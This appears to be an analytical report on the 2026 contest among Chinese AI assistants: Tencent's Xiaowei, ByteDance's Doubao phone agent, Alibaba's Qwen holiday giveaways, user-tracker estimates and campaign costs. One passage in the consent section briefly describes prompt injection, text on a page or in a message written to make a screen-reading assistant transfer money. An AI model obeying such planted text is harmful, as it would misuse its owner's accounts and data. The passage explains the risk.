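In late October Tencent still wasn't accepting developer-mode services for general review, and it warned companies to keep the new code out of their live mini-programs. The early partners had apparently joined by working directly with WeChat. TMTPost reports that Trip.com connected in April, almost two months before the guide appeared. Tencent opened general submissions in November, according to DoNews' *微信11月推出十大功能更新，覆盖小程序、公众号、视频号及企微* (2026), an automatically generated summary of WeChat's updates.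 An independent café therefore couldn't start offering its own functions to Xiaowei until nine months after the holiday.

Lau says the slow start is partly deliberate. When an analyst compared Xiaowei with Muse, Meta's personal agent, Lau agreed that Muse was more powerful and said Tencent had intended this. Tencent wanted to give everyone a good enough assistant first and expected to match Muse in a year or 18 months. The plan is sensible for an app that also holds people's money and family conversations, but it doesn't explain why Tencent missed its own release date.

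### How Doubao operates other companies' apps

ByteDance has no equivalent of WeChat's mini-programs and fewer shops than Alibaba. But Doubao has a large audience, and some phone makers want a better assistant. With a phone maker's help, Doubao can try to use other companies' apps.

Phones normally keep apps apart, so a chatbot can't press the buttons in a banking app. But the phone's maker can give an assistant special permission to see the screen and send taps to other apps. Doubao's model processes what is on the screen and selects where to tap, and the phone treats the tap like one from a finger. The assistant then checks the result and repeats the process until it has finished or needs help.

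To order the coffee, the assistant might open Luckin's app, find the nearest branch, choose a 25-yuan latte and continue to the checkout. It could also compare prices across several delivery apps, including apps from companies that would never connect to Doubao. The café doesn't need to write any functions for the assistant, or even know that an AI is placing the order.

The same freedom makes errors more likely. A pop-up may cover the right button, or the assistant may mistake a paid extra for part of the drink. When Luckin redesigns its app, a person notices that the menu has moved, but software that learned the old layout may tap in the wrong place. WeChat's developer mode avoids many of these errors because the café gives the AI a function for placing the order and an exact code for the drink.

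ByteDance released a preview of the phone assistant in December 2025 on a ZTE Nubia phone. Within days, WeChat was logging out users who let the assistant operate it, or warning them about an abnormal login. WeChat said it had taken no special action and the assistant had probably triggered existing security controls. Users reported similar trouble with Taobao and Alipay, and some banking apps asked them to turn the assistant off before continuing.

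ByteDance gave way quickly, and on 3 December it removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Two days later it announced limits on using the assistant for financial apps, some games and collecting rewards. ByteDance argued that customers had to authorize the assistant, which handed control back to them for sensitive steps such as payment. Those safeguards didn't help if the bank or the messaging app refused to continue.

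The Spring Festival campaigns help explain the limit on rewards. An assistant that could tap all night would let one person collect prizes meant for many, and the company paying for the prizes would learn very little about what people wanted.

ByteDance launched a consumer version on 14 September 2026. According to Ma Tong (2026), in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, users could start it with a voice command or a special button, it could remember more about them, and ByteDance put more emphasis on stability than it had in the preview. If a user asked for a car to the office, the assistant would confirm the usual address, choose the type of car and start the order.

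The feature that had caused the trouble in December was now in beta. ByteDance said the feature would carry out tasks across apps with simulated taps and "supported tools". Supported tools are presumably connections that the other services have accepted, so ByteDance seems to have moved some way toward asking permission. But it kept simulated taps, and calling the feature a beta prepares customers for apps that block it.

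ZTE planned to launch the NaviX Ultra, with Doubao's assistant, two days later and advertised it as the first "AI agent smartphone". The telecom analyst Ma Jihua called the assistant an improvement to existing phones that wasn't enough to reshape the industry. He thought its future depended on deeper integration with apps. Today, a user can ask Doubao to order coffee, but if the café's app blocks the assistant, they have to place the order themselves.

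### WeChat's deal with the phone makers

Six months after the trouble with Doubao, WeChat began accepting some commands from phone makers' assistants. *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo were working with WeChat to let people send messages or start voice and video calls this way. Honor had already introduced the feature on some phones through its assistant, Yoyo. Apple's Siri could send WeChat messages before this, but Tencent had kept outside assistants from doing much more in the app.

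Under the new arrangement, a user can tell Yoyo to message a colleague about getting coffee. Yoyo passes the command through a connection that WeChat recognizes, so it doesn't have to find the colleague's name on the screen. If Yoyo misunderstands, it may send an awkward message, but it doesn't gain control of the rest of WeChat.

Messages and calls are also the safest features for WeChat to share. Users still have to contact their friends through WeChat, so Yoyo gives them another way to use the app and doesn't replace it. An outside assistant that searched every mini-program and chose a café would take over the job that Tencent wants Xiaowei to do.

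Cheng also reports in China Daily that Honor had connected to WeChat's AI through a protocol that lets agents work together, and that the other four phone makers were expected to follow. A phone's assistant might eventually pass the coffee request to Xiaowei, which would find the mini-program. The phone maker would then control where the request starts, but Tencent would still choose the café.

That division could suit both sides for a while, because phone makers get a more useful assistant without signing up every restaurant in China, and Tencent keeps the payment. They would still compete over who chooses which business gets the order. Tencent's management has argued that an operating system should stay neutral and shouldn't take over an app's functions without permission. Café owners could make the same argument about WeChat, because it is no longer just a neutral host for their mini-programs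 once Xiaowei decides which café gets the order.

### Whose permission should count

WeChat and the banks have a serious security argument. Scammers persuade people to install software that controls their phones, then use it to empty their accounts. A bank that notices unusual taps may be seeing fraud in progress. If it makes an exception for Doubao, it needs a reliable way to tell Doubao from criminal software that imitates it.

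Even an honest assistant can follow the wrong instructions, because a web page or message can contain text written to mislead an AI, such as an order to transfer money before continuing. A person would probably find such an order absurd, but an assistant that reads the screen has to distinguish its owner's request from everything else it reads. Asking the owner to confirm payments limits the damage, but it doesn't stop the assistant from sending a private address to the wrong person.

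Consent is complicated because a WeChat conversation belongs to more than one person. Someone may let Doubao read their messages to find out where to buy the coffee, but their friend in the same conversation never agreed to it. The same objection applies when Xiaowei summarizes a group chat, although Tencent already holds those messages. According to Huxiu's summary, Tencent has been cautious about giving Xiaowei access to a user's whole chat history.

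ByteDance's best answer is that the account holder should decide. People can let a relative order coffee on their phone, and they have good reasons to want similar help from software, especially if they have poor eyesight or find apps confusing. If every app owner can refuse, customers get only the assistants that the largest companies approve. The owner of the most popular app can also block a better assistant just as it begins to attract users.

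The companies raising the security concerns have commercial reasons to do so. Tencent sells advertising and payment services that a successful Doubao would weaken, and Alibaba wants people to shop through Qwen. It is also hard to argue that reading the screen is always too dangerous, since Xiaowei operated many mini-programs that way in its own test. Tencent can reply that it required the developers' authorization and could control what happened inside WeChat. Doubao had permission from the customer and the phone maker, but not from WeChat.

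The deal with the phone makers fits either explanation. Sending a message through an approved connection is much safer than letting an assistant tap anywhere, so WeChat may have been waiting for a secure method. The phone makers also have no sizable rival to WeChat, while ByteDance competes with Tencent for attention and advertising. Neither Chang nor Cheng lists ZTE, whose Nubia phones carry Doubao, among the makers working with WeChat. ZTE sells far fewer phones than the five makers they name, so its absence may mean little.

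A fairer test would be whether Tencent would offer ByteDance the same limited connection on the same terms. If Tencent refused even that, security would be a much weaker explanation. If ByteDance turned the offer down because it wanted control of the whole screen, Tencent's position would look better.

Chinese courts have given platforms some support. In 2016 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled against Maimai, a professional networking app, for taking user data from the social network Weibo. It held that a company gathering such data through a platform's open interface needs permission from both the platform and the users. Tencent could rely on this reasoning if Doubao collected information from WeChat. But Maimai used the data in its own social network, and a court might see less harm in an assistant that reads a menu only long enough to place an order.

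Both sides could invoke the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. It prohibits companies from using technical means to disrupt another company's lawful online service, so an app owner might complain about simulated taps. It also prohibits companies from maliciously making their services incompatible with someone else's, so ByteDance could complain when an app logs its users out. The outcome would depend largely on whether the app owner had a genuine security reason.

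Regulators have pushed platforms to open up before. In September 2021 the industry ministry told the large platforms to stop blocking one another's links, and WeChat then let people open more outside links in chats. But a link only takes someone to another company's page, where they still place the order themselves. The ministry didn't require WeChat to let outside software operate its users' accounts. WeChat also continued to block links that broke its own rules, including Yuanbao and Qwen links in February 2026.

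TMTPost, citing the trade press, reports that a mandatory national standard on the security of agent applications is in preparation, and that it would require clear authorization and a record of what the agent did. Such a record would help settle who was to blame for a wrong order or a stolen payment. It would also make approved assistants easier to recognize, so a bank or WeChat would have less reason to treat every simulated tap as an attack. But if the standard required the app owner's authorization as well as the customer's, Doubao could still order the coffee only from companies that agreed to let it in, as in December 2025.

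## How many users stayed

February's free-drink giveaway showed that Qwen could place orders. Whether its new customers came back is harder to tell, because the companies published only selected figures. Tencent announced that more than 50 million people had used Yuanbao on its best day. Alibaba announced orders but no official count of daily users, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026). Any comparison of the apps therefore has to rely on outside firms' estimates of how many people use them.

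These trackers agree that Doubao kept growing and Yuanbao shrank after the holiday. Qwen kept many of the people it had gained, but most of them open it only occasionally. The trackers' estimates of more exact figures, such as how many people used Qwen on its busiest day, differ by a factor of more than two.

### How the trackers count

An outside firm can't see Alibaba's servers, so it usually tracks app use on a sample of phones and scales up the result. If people open Doubao on 15 of every 100 phones in the sample on a given day, and a billion phones are in use, the firm estimates 150 million daily users. The estimate depends on whose phones are in the sample. Nearly half of Qwen's holiday orders came from counties and rural areas, so a sample drawn mostly from big cities would miss many of its customers.

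QuestMobile's *Company Profile* describes databases covering apps, mini-programs and media, but the published summaries of its AI figures give no sample size or margin of error. QuestMobile counts AI-native apps separately from AI features inside other apps and from phone makers' built-in assistants, as TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) explains. Its figures for AI-native apps therefore leave out a lot of AI use, although many people use all three kinds. In September 2026 it counted 546 million users of AI-native apps, 639 million users of AI inside other apps and 783 million users of phone makers' AI, according to 杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*.

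Xsignal, another Chinese data firm, takes its figures from a database called AI Holo. The firm's main count for Doubao adds website visitors to app users. Doubao had 528 million monthly users in June by that count (杜 and 罗, *AI App半年考*, Beijing News, 2026). The app alone had 468 million (虎嗅, *Xsignal发布2026年上半年全球AI应用发展分析报告*, 2026).

QuestMobile's half-year figure for Doubao was 382 million, which is 86 million lower than Xsignal's even when both leave out the website. The firms are much closer on Qwen's app, which Xsignal puts at 180 million and QuestMobile at 167 million. Xsignal's figure is 23 per cent higher for Doubao but only 8 per cent higher for Qwen, so adding a fixed percentage won't convert one firm's figures into the other's.

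The third tracker, AICPB, is a website that follows Chinese chatbots. Pan and Goh reported its holiday figures for Reuters and called them a private survey, but did not explain how the site made its estimates. A fourth firm, iResearch, publishes an index of daily use instead of a number of users. Its *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) combines use of apps, websites and AI models that individuals access through their own software, and the average company scores 100.

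Xsignal and QuestMobile both found that Doubao was growing, but mixing their figures can make it appear to shrink. Xsignal's 528 million users for June and QuestMobile's 419 million for September would suggest that it lost more than 100 million over the summer.

Companies' own figures aren't a reliable check either, because the companies may be counting something different. QuestMobile put WeChat's monthly users at 1.154 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026), while Tencent reports 1.44 billion accounts. Tencent's total includes users abroad, and one person can have two accounts.

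### The holiday peaks

QuestMobile's daily figures for the holiday come from a Morgan Stanley review that Wallstreetcn reported in March. The table sets them beside AICPB's.

| Assistant | QuestMobile, before | QuestMobile, peak | AICPB, early February | AICPB, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 84 million (10 February) | 144.5 million (16 February) | about 25 million | over 100 million (16 February) |
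| Qwen | about 17 million | 73.5 million (7 February) | under 10 million | 30 million (16 February) |
| Yuanbao | 7 million (January) | 40.5 million (16 February) | 20 million | 50 million (16 February) |

Doubao is first on both counts, but QuestMobile puts Qwen well ahead of Yuanbao, while AICPB puts it well behind.

QuestMobile's figures for Qwen fit the number of orders better than AICPB's do. People placed about 120 million orders through Qwen between 6 and 12 February, or 17 million a day. QuestMobile counted 14.8 million people taking part in the campaign on the first day and 19.7 million on the second, which is about the number the orders would suggest. If Qwen never had more than 30 million users in a day, as AICPB estimates, well over half of them would have had to place an order every day that week. AICPB's figure is still possible, because some people used several vouchers in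 a day.

QuestMobile's date for the peak in Qwen's use is also more plausible than AICPB's. Alibaba released the vouchers on February 6, and QuestMobile puts the peak on the 7th, as the news was spreading. AICPB puts it nine days later, on Lunar New Year's Eve, when many tea shops were closing for the holiday.

For Yuanbao, however, AICPB's peak of 50 million is closer to Tencent's figure than QuestMobile's 40.5 million is. Tencent may have counted people who used Yuanbao outside the stand-alone app.

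The starting levels differ even more than the peaks. Yuanbao's may differ partly because Tencent began giving out red packets on 1 February, so AICPB's early-February figure would include people who had come for the money, while QuestMobile's January figure would not. That can't explain the gap for Doubao, which had 84 million daily users before its campaign by one count and about 25 million by the other. The higher figure is more believable. QuestMobile put Doubao's weekly users at an average of 179 million in early 2026, and with only 25 million daily users, the average weekly user would have opened it on just one day a week.

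QuestMobile's starting figure for Qwen is also questionable. Wallstreetcn gives 17 million both as Qwen's daily users before the campaign and as its average weekly users since the start of the year. These figures are hard to reconcile unless use jumped just before the vouchers came out. Qwen had only 8.7 million weekly users in December, so it may have had far fewer than 17 million users on an ordinary day in January.

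Only about a quarter of the people who opened Qwen on its busiest day took part in the campaign, by QuestMobile's count. Qwen had about 56 million more users that day than before, so around 37 million extra people must have opened the app without taking part. Some were probably curious. Others had presumably come for a voucher and found that the page wouldn't load, but they still counted as users.

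Baidu had no such surge. Its separate Ernie app peaked at 826,000 daily users, against an average of 627,000, and use of Baidu's main app fell week by week from the start of the year, despite the campaign there. The rewards may have got existing users to try Ernie's features, but they evidently didn't bring many new people to Baidu.

### Many orders, little time

People placed about 200 million orders through Qwen between 6 and 23 February. These included 102 million drinks, of which 55.2 million were milk tea, 35.2 million fruit tea and 11.4 million coffee. People also ordered eggs, flights and hotel rooms.

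Orders fell from 17 million a day in the first week to about 7 million a day between 12 and 23 February, although Alibaba gave every user ten more vouchers on 14 February. Part of the fall must be due to shops closing for the holiday, and part to people wanting less tea after the first week.

Most customers also placed very few orders. Alibaba said that by 17 February more than 130 million people had used Qwen to make their first purchase through an AI assistant. Even if nobody else joined in the following six days, 200 million orders would average only about 1.5 per person. A user who brought in enough friends could collect 21 vouchers in the first round alone, and everyone got ten in the second. So the typical customer seems to have ordered one or two drinks and left most of the available money unspent. This suggests that many people thought another tea wasn't worth the trouble of inviting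 friends or ordering through a chatbot.

The campaign reached smaller places better than it reached older people. Alibaba said that more than 4 million people aged 60 and over had placed orders. They made up only about 3 per cent of the 130 million first-time buyers. The same age group makes up 5.1 per cent of generative AI users in CNNIC's survey, so older people were probably rarer among Qwen's holiday customers than among AI users generally.

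As Qwen gained users, the average time each one spent in it fell. It was 6.3 minutes a day before the campaign, 7 in the week the vouchers came out, 5 in the next week and 3 in the week of 16 to 22 February. Doubao's average fell much less, from 10.2 minutes to 8.7, even in the week of the Gala. Yuanbao's was about 6.5 minutes over the three weeks, roughly a third less than in January.

The average time users spend in an app can fall without anyone losing interest. If one regular user spends 6 minutes a day in Qwen and three newcomers arrive who spend 2 minutes each ordering tea, the average drops from 6 minutes to 3, although the regular user still spends 6.

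An assistant that places orders ought to be quick, because a customer is better served by buying a cinema ticket in 2 minutes than in 10. Morgan Stanley treated Qwen's short visits as a weakness, which they would be in an app that people use for conversation. A more useful measure for Qwen would be how many people ordered a second time without a voucher, but Alibaba hasn't published that.

### Why Qwen's early retention looked so good

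Both trackers found that Qwen retained its users best in the days after New Year's Eve. By AICPB's count, it still had 22 million daily users on 21 February, almost three-quarters of its peak. Yuanbao's use fell most sharply and, by QuestMobile's figures, was soon close to its pre-campaign level. Doubao's use dropped from its peak but stayed above its earlier level. AICPB attributed Qwen's retention to the app's focus on practical, everyday uses.

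Alibaba was still paying people to use Qwen, though. ByteDance's cash draws had ended on 16 February and Tencent's campaign had wound down, but Qwen's vouchers remained valid until 3 March. Someone with three left on 21 February still had 75 yuan to spend through the app. Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's warning that the extensions might account for part of Qwen's strength.

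A fair comparison would measure each app the same number of days after its rewards stopped. The fifth day after the last rewards was 21 February for Doubao and 8 March for Qwen, but none of the published figures covers Qwen on 8 March.

The monthly figures have the same problem through March. QuestMobile put Qwen at 166 million users that month, according to 每日新闻摘录's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026). That figure still includes people who spent their last voucher on 2 March and then deleted Qwen. April was the first month without any holiday vouchers.

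Qwen kept a large audience after its vouchers expired. Xsignal put its monthly users at 170 to 190 million from March to May, and QuestMobile's half-year figure of 167 million was almost the same as its March figure. However, the vouchers had made Qwen's retention look better in late February than it really was.

The published figures are totals, so the users counted later may not be the same people who joined during the campaign. Measuring retention requires following those who joined. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who spoke to Michigan Public, ordered a free milk tea through Qwen, never used it again and went back to Doubao. If someone else started using Qwen in May, the total would be the same as if Li had stayed.

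### From spring to autumn

Xsignal's figures are the best record of the whole year because they begin before the holiday. The table shows monthly users. Most of the approximate figures are calculated from percentage changes that the Beijing News reported.

| Month in 2026 | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | about 330 million | 72 million | – |
| February | – | 322 million | about 130 million |
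| March to May | about 500 million | 170 to 190 million | – |
| June | 528 million | about 207 million | 79 million |
| July | 529 million | 177 million | about 74 million |
| August | 553 million | 175 million | 68 million |

Qwen gained 250 million monthly users between January and February. In June it still had about 135 million more than in January, or 54 per cent of the gain, and in August it had 103 million more, or 41 per cent. These percentages compare total users, so they could overstate how many of February's newcomers stayed. They are still far higher than the share Baidu kept after its 2019 campaign, which was at most a tenth. The comparison favours Qwen, however, because Baidu's figure was for daily users, and monthly users are much easier to keep.

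June also seems to have been an unusually good month. *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reported that 13 of the 20 largest AI apps lost users in July. Doubao's study app lost 40 per cent of its users, so the end of the school term was probably one cause. The "618" shopping festival may have helped Qwen in June. The August figures are therefore a safer guide to how many users Alibaba kept.

Yuanbao's monthly user count fell more slowly than its daily use had in February. It fell in May and again in June, when it was nearly 40 per cent below its February level, and 杜 and 罗 found further losses in July and August. Tencent had begun putting its effort into Xiaowei and into WorkBuddy, an agent for office work, so the decline doesn't mean that its customers were giving up on AI. But the company had spent a billion yuan on red packets to promote Yuanbao.

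The order was much the same in QuestMobile's September figures. Doubao had 419 million monthly users, up 74 million since March. Qwen had 158 million, down 8 million over the same period, and DeepSeek had 123 million. Taobao had 983 million monthly users in QuestMobile's half-year ranking, about six times as many as Qwen, so most of Alibaba's shoppers were still not using the stand-alone assistant.

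The gap is wider when measured by how often people use the apps. In September, each app's average user opened Doubao 72 times, DeepSeek about 65 times, Yuanbao 38.7 times and Qwen fewer than 20 times, according to *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一* (李, 2026). Multiplying each app's number of users by their average number of uses gives Doubao at least nine times as many total uses as Qwen.

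Yuanbao's remaining users were therefore about twice as active as Qwen's. Average activity rises when casual users leave an app, so the gap is less impressive than it sounds. Still, it suggests that Yuanbao has a small group of regular users and that much of Qwen's larger audience visits rarely.

Daily figures suggest the same. On 30 September QuestMobile counted 181 million people using Doubao, or 43 per cent of its monthly users, and 29 million using Qwen, or only 18 per cent of its monthly users. If the day was typical, the average Doubao user opens it on about 13 days a month and the average Qwen user on 5 or 6.

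Using an app five or six days a month could be enough for shopping, since few people book a flight every day, but it is rather low for an AI gateway. Someone who asks Doubao a question on 13 days and orders a takeaway through Qwen on 2 of them prefers Doubao as an assistant.

The newest figures, for October, cover office assistants. QuestMobile counted 193 million monthly users across phones, computers and the web, 84 per cent more than in July, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen Office led with 46.7 million, followed by Tencent's WorkBuddy with 36.7 million and ByteDance's Doubao Work with 19.3 million.

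A month earlier, QuestMobile had put Qwen Office at 7.9 million users. The nearly sixfold rise may be real, or QuestMobile may have started counting people who use Qwen Office inside DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app. Xsignal had counted 1.2 million users in August. These products are too new, and the estimates too far apart, to judge whether Alibaba has found a better way to win regular users than giving away tea.

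### What each added user cost

Dividing a campaign's cost by the number of daily users it added gives a rough cost per added user. The calculation below uses QuestMobile's user figures for the peak day, the lower end of Morgan Stanley's spending estimates for Alibaba and ByteDance, and Tencent's announced budget.

| Company | Spending | Daily users added at the peak | Cost per added user |
|---|---|---|---|
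| Alibaba | 5 billion yuan | 56.5 million | 88 yuan |
| Tencent | 1 billion yuan | 33.5 million | 30 yuan |
| ByteDance | 1.5 billion yuan | 60.5 million | 25 yuan |

Alibaba appears to have paid about three times as much per user as its rivals. The order is the same with AICPB's figures, which work out to about 33 yuan per user for Tencent, about 20 for ByteDance and less than 250 for Alibaba. The Alibaba figure is an upper limit because AICPB says only that Qwen started with fewer than 10 million users.

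The exact costs per added user are unreliable. Alibaba's falls from 88 yuan to 53 if it spent only the three billion yuan it announced, or to 76 if Qwen had 8 million daily users before the campaign instead of 17 million. ByteDance's 25 yuan is a minimum, because the 1.5 billion yuan behind it covers little more than the estimated value of its prizes. Tencent's cost was probably higher than estimated too, because it also paid for advertising. If the whole 3.5 billion yuan rise in its marketing expenses that quarter had gone to Yuanbao, each added user would have cost 104 yuan. Some of that money promoted games, so the true figure lies between the original estimate and 104 yuan.

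Baidu's 500 million yuan divided by the 199,000 daily users that the Ernie app added comes to about 2,500 yuan each. This figure is meaningless because Baidu was mostly paying people to use Ernie inside its search app.

Timing distorts Alibaba's result in particular. Qwen's use peaked on the second day of its campaign, when Alibaba had spent only a small part of the money. Most of the vouchers went to people who ordered after the peak, so the spending covered repeat visits and users who arrived later as well as the 56.5 million. The vouchers also paid for drinks people ordered, while Tencent's red packets did little more than get people to open an app.

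A more useful measure is how much the companies paid for each user they still had months later, which can be calculated for Qwen from Xsignal's monthly figures. Five billion yuan divided by the 135 million users Qwen added between January and June is about 37 yuan each, or 49 yuan if the period runs to August. That is close to the 40 yuan in the earlier payback example, in which a user placed two 30-yuan orders a month and the company took almost two years to recover its money. Nobody outside Alibaba knows whether these users order that often.

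The same calculation for Doubao gives about 8 yuan per monthly user in June. Xsignal's January figure for Yuanbao isn't public, but even if all 79 million of its June users had come for the red packets, each would have cost Tencent about 13 yuan.

Alibaba's cost per added user looks far higher when only daily users are counted. Qwen had 29 million daily users on 30 September, 12 million more than QuestMobile's starting level of 17 million, so each additional one cost more than 400 yuan. With a starting level of 8 million, the cost would be about 240 yuan. Alibaba therefore paid a reasonable price for occasional users but a very high one for daily users. The cost per daily user matters more if Alibaba wanted Qwen to be the place where people start.

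### How much of the growth the giveaways caused

All these sums attribute every user the apps gained to the campaigns, which can't be right. On an ordinary Wednesday in September, Doubao had 181 million daily users, 36 million more than on the night of the Gala, so at least 36 million of them had not opened it that night. It also gained nearly 14 million monthly users in June alone, months after the last prize.

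ByteDance also released Seedance 2.0 on 12 February and a new version of Doubao's main model on 14 February, after QuestMobile had measured Doubao's starting level but before the Gala. Some people would have opened the app that week to try the new models even without the giveaways, and the Gala partly advertised those models.

The evidence that vouchers attracted users is stronger for Qwen, whose users more than quadrupled in one month, just as Alibaba began giving away tea. But Qwen's audience was already growing in January, when Alibaba connected the app to Taobao and Fliggy after relaunching it in November. After the holiday, the company put Qwen into cars, phones and headphones. Alibaba's count of people who first shopped with AI through Qwen rose from 130 million in mid-February to 250 million by the summer, so a large share of them arrived after Lunar New Year's Day. Some used the remaining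 vouchers, and others may have come because ordering had become easier or because a friend showed them how.

The whole market was also growing. CNNIC counted around 100 million more generative AI users in China in June than in December. But Doubao and Qwen accounted for 88.7 per cent of the net growth among the 50 largest Chinese AI apps in the first half of the year, according to Xsignal.

DeepSeek didn't run a giveaway, so it provides a rough test of what might have happened to Qwen without one. Xsignal found that DeepSeek's monthly users reached a half-year high in April, when it released a preview of its V4 model, and had fallen back to their start-of-year level by July. If Qwen had followed the same path, it would have had about 72 million users in July instead of 177 million. That estimate is probably too low, since DeepSeek was already well known and had no Taobao to connect to. But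 the comparison does suggest that market growth alone wouldn't have more than doubled Qwen's audience.

A better model can bring in users as suddenly as a voucher. Kimi, an assistant from the start-up Moonshot AI, gained 16 million monthly users in July, a rise of 62 per cent, when the company released its K3 model. Kimi received so many requests that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. A month later, in August, it had kept about 54 per cent of the gain, the same share that Qwen had kept by June, four months after its peak.

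## Whether the holiday was a turning point

Semafor published the Midway comparison on 10 February 2026, six days before the Gala. In the brief quotes it published, the unnamed analyst called the fight "a turning point in the bigger war" but didn't explain what losing "the entire future" would look like. Semafor called the week pivotal both because of the vouchers and because Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were about to release new versions of their main AI models.

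In June 1942, American aircraft sank four Japanese aircraft carriers near Midway, an atoll in the Pacific, and the United States lost one carrier. Japan couldn't quickly replace the ships, and the Americans increasingly chose where the two navies fought.

If February 2026 was a battle of that kind, at least one company should have lost something it couldn't soon replace, the order of the leaders should have changed for good, and the result should have shaped later contests. These tests are demanding, and the comparison has failed before. China Trade News used it for Alipay's red packets in 2015, but Alipay and WeChat Pay went on to share the market.

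### The case for a turning point

Qwen's rise is the best evidence that the holiday changed something. It ranked fifth among AI-native apps by weekly users in December 2025 and second by monthly users in September 2026, more than six months after the last voucher. By Xsignal's count, Doubao had about 4.6 times as many monthly users as Qwen in January and 3.2 times as many in August.

Qwen also rose in a monthly ranking by The Beijing News and Xsignal of how much attention AI apps get across the media. 杜 and 罗 report that Doubao had led the ranking for nine months, including the holiday, but Qwen came first in April, May and June. Doubao fell to third in June, the same month its user numbers reached a record, so media attention is a poor guide to how many people use an app.

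More people were using AI-native apps overall. QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users in June 2026, 85.4 per cent more than a year earlier (杨, 2026, *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告*). Its September figure was 546 million, up 82.1 per cent. These percentages imply about 269 million users in June 2025 and 300 million that September. The apps therefore gained about 10 million users a month in the summer of 2025, 22 million a month over the next nine months, and 16 million a month in the summer of 2026.

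Growth was fastest in the period that included the holiday, but that period ran to the end of June. 杨 reports that QuestMobile puts the "watershed" in the second quarter, when use of AI-native apps began to climb steeply. By then the holiday vouchers had expired. People who first tried an assistant in February may have started using it regularly in April, but DeepSeek also released a preview of its V4 model that month.

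In TMTPost's *从硅谷到春晚* (2026), a growth marketer complains that public reviews of Chinese subsidies, from taxi rides in 2014 to the AI red packets, never account for how many new users would have come anyway. If a subsidy brings in 10 million people and 6 million of them would have joined within three months without it, the cost per additional user is two and a half times the apparent cost.

A company can measure the effect of a giveaway by withholding the offer from a random 5 per cent or so of eligible users and comparing the two groups a month or two later. That would have been awkward for Alibaba, since users without a voucher would soon have heard about the free tea from their friends. Qwen rose in the rankings, but without such a comparison, the holiday's contribution can only be estimated roughly.

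Chen Lei, a leader at a major AI model company, expected the holiday to marginalize smaller chatbot makers. Chen argued in Deep News' *AI Industry Chain Heats Up as Tech Giants Battle for Dominance* that a newcomer would now have to spend as much as the giants. By May, the four largest AI-native apps had nearly 90 per cent of the top ten's users, according to QuestMobile figures in TMTPost. But the four included DeepSeek, which hadn't paid for a giveaway, and left out Ernie, even though its owner, Baidu, had paid for one. Users were also already concentrated in a few apps before the holiday.

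### The case against

Doubao led before and after the holiday. Its lead over Qwen grew from about 258 million monthly users in January to 378 million in August, though it shrank as a ratio. The two had looked much closer for a few days in February. On 15 February, Wu Jia, who runs Alibaba's consumer AI business, said that Qwen's daily users were approaching Doubao's and that the campaign had cost far more than its original budget. By 30 September, Qwen had less than a sixth of Doubao's daily users.

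DeepSeek's ranking is hard to explain if the giveaways decided the order. It ran no comparable campaign, yet it was third in September, with more than three times as many monthly users as Yuanbao. It had lost second place to Qwen and had 15.2 per cent fewer users than a year before, according to Blue Whale News' *腾讯AI内部赛马，元宝为何输？* (2026). But it had been losing ground since the summer of 2025, long before the giveaways.

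Tencent comes closest to having lost in February. In November its president, Martin Lau, admitted that Yuanbao had been less successful than the company expected. He said Tencent had sharply cut spending on it and no longer treated user numbers as its only goal, according to ITHome's *腾讯大幅削减元宝投入* (2026).

The holiday was a setback Tencent could afford. Its revenue for the September quarter rose 8 per cent to 207.3 billion yuan. Adjusted operating profit fell 6 per cent, but would have risen 8 per cent without its new AI products. The holiday was long over by then, so these costs came from AI development that Tencent had chosen to continue.

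Tencent also still had WeChat, so it could try again with Xiaowei when Yuanbao faded. Xiaowei had 30 million daily users in November, about as many as QuestMobile counted for Qwen at the end of September. The two counts may not be comparable, but if they are roughly right, Tencent caught up with Qwen's daily audience without a second billion-yuan giveaway.

Tencent's hardest loss to reverse may be in users' habits. GeekPark's *腾讯想对豆包，再来一次「偷袭珍珠港」* (2026) argues that people are now used to asking Doubao first, and that rivals have more or less missed their chance to catch up with a similar chatbot. Tencent has failed to break such a habit before. It spent 2 billion yuan on its search engine, Soso, and promoted it throughout QQ, its older messaging service, but people kept using Baidu. In 2013 Tencent gave up and put Soso into Sogou, a rival search company, in return for a stake.

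GeekPark makes a good case that the habit is real, but not that the holiday created it. It attributes Doubao's lead to users ByteDance sent over from its other apps, a practice that began well before February.

Baidu's later decline should encourage Tencent. Baidu lost much of its dominance in search when people began looking for videos in Douyin and articles in WeChat, not because a single search engine replaced it. By early 2025, according to GeekPark, people made 5.3 billion searches a day in Douyin, more than 1 billion in WeChat and only 300 million in Baidu's app.

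Tencent is now trying something similar against Doubao. It has built Yuanbao's search into more than 50 of its products, so someone reading a long article in WeChat can ask for a summary without opening another app. But many people who do this don't know they are using Yuanbao, so they won't think of it the next time they have a question.

Baidu's search business is arguably a better candidate for a decisive loss. QuestMobile found that the average user of a search app opened it 21.7 per cent less often than in August 2025, and it attributes the decline to AI-native apps. But Baidu's advertising revenue was already falling before the holiday, and Baidu's giveaway was too small to have changed much.

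Some people doubted at the time that the holiday could decide the contest. Chen Lei said one holiday was too short to produce a winner and predicted a long contest, like the one in food delivery. In the same article, Wang Wei, an internet analyst at UBS Securities, expected agents to work first inside single apps, then across one company's services, then across different companies' services, and finally with one another. On Wang's account, most of the contest still lay ahead in February, since Alibaba had only just connected Qwen to its own services and other companies had resisted Doubao's attempt to operate their apps.

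### Three kinds of gateway

QuestMobile had described the market as a race between chatbots, but its October report divides it into three kinds of gateway, each suited to a different moment.

| Gateway | Examples | When it is useful | Monthly users, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-native apps | Doubao, Qwen, DeepSeek | The user has only a vague idea of what they need | 546 million |
| AI inside existing apps | Xiaowei in WeChat, Alipay's AI features | The user knows what they want | 639 million |
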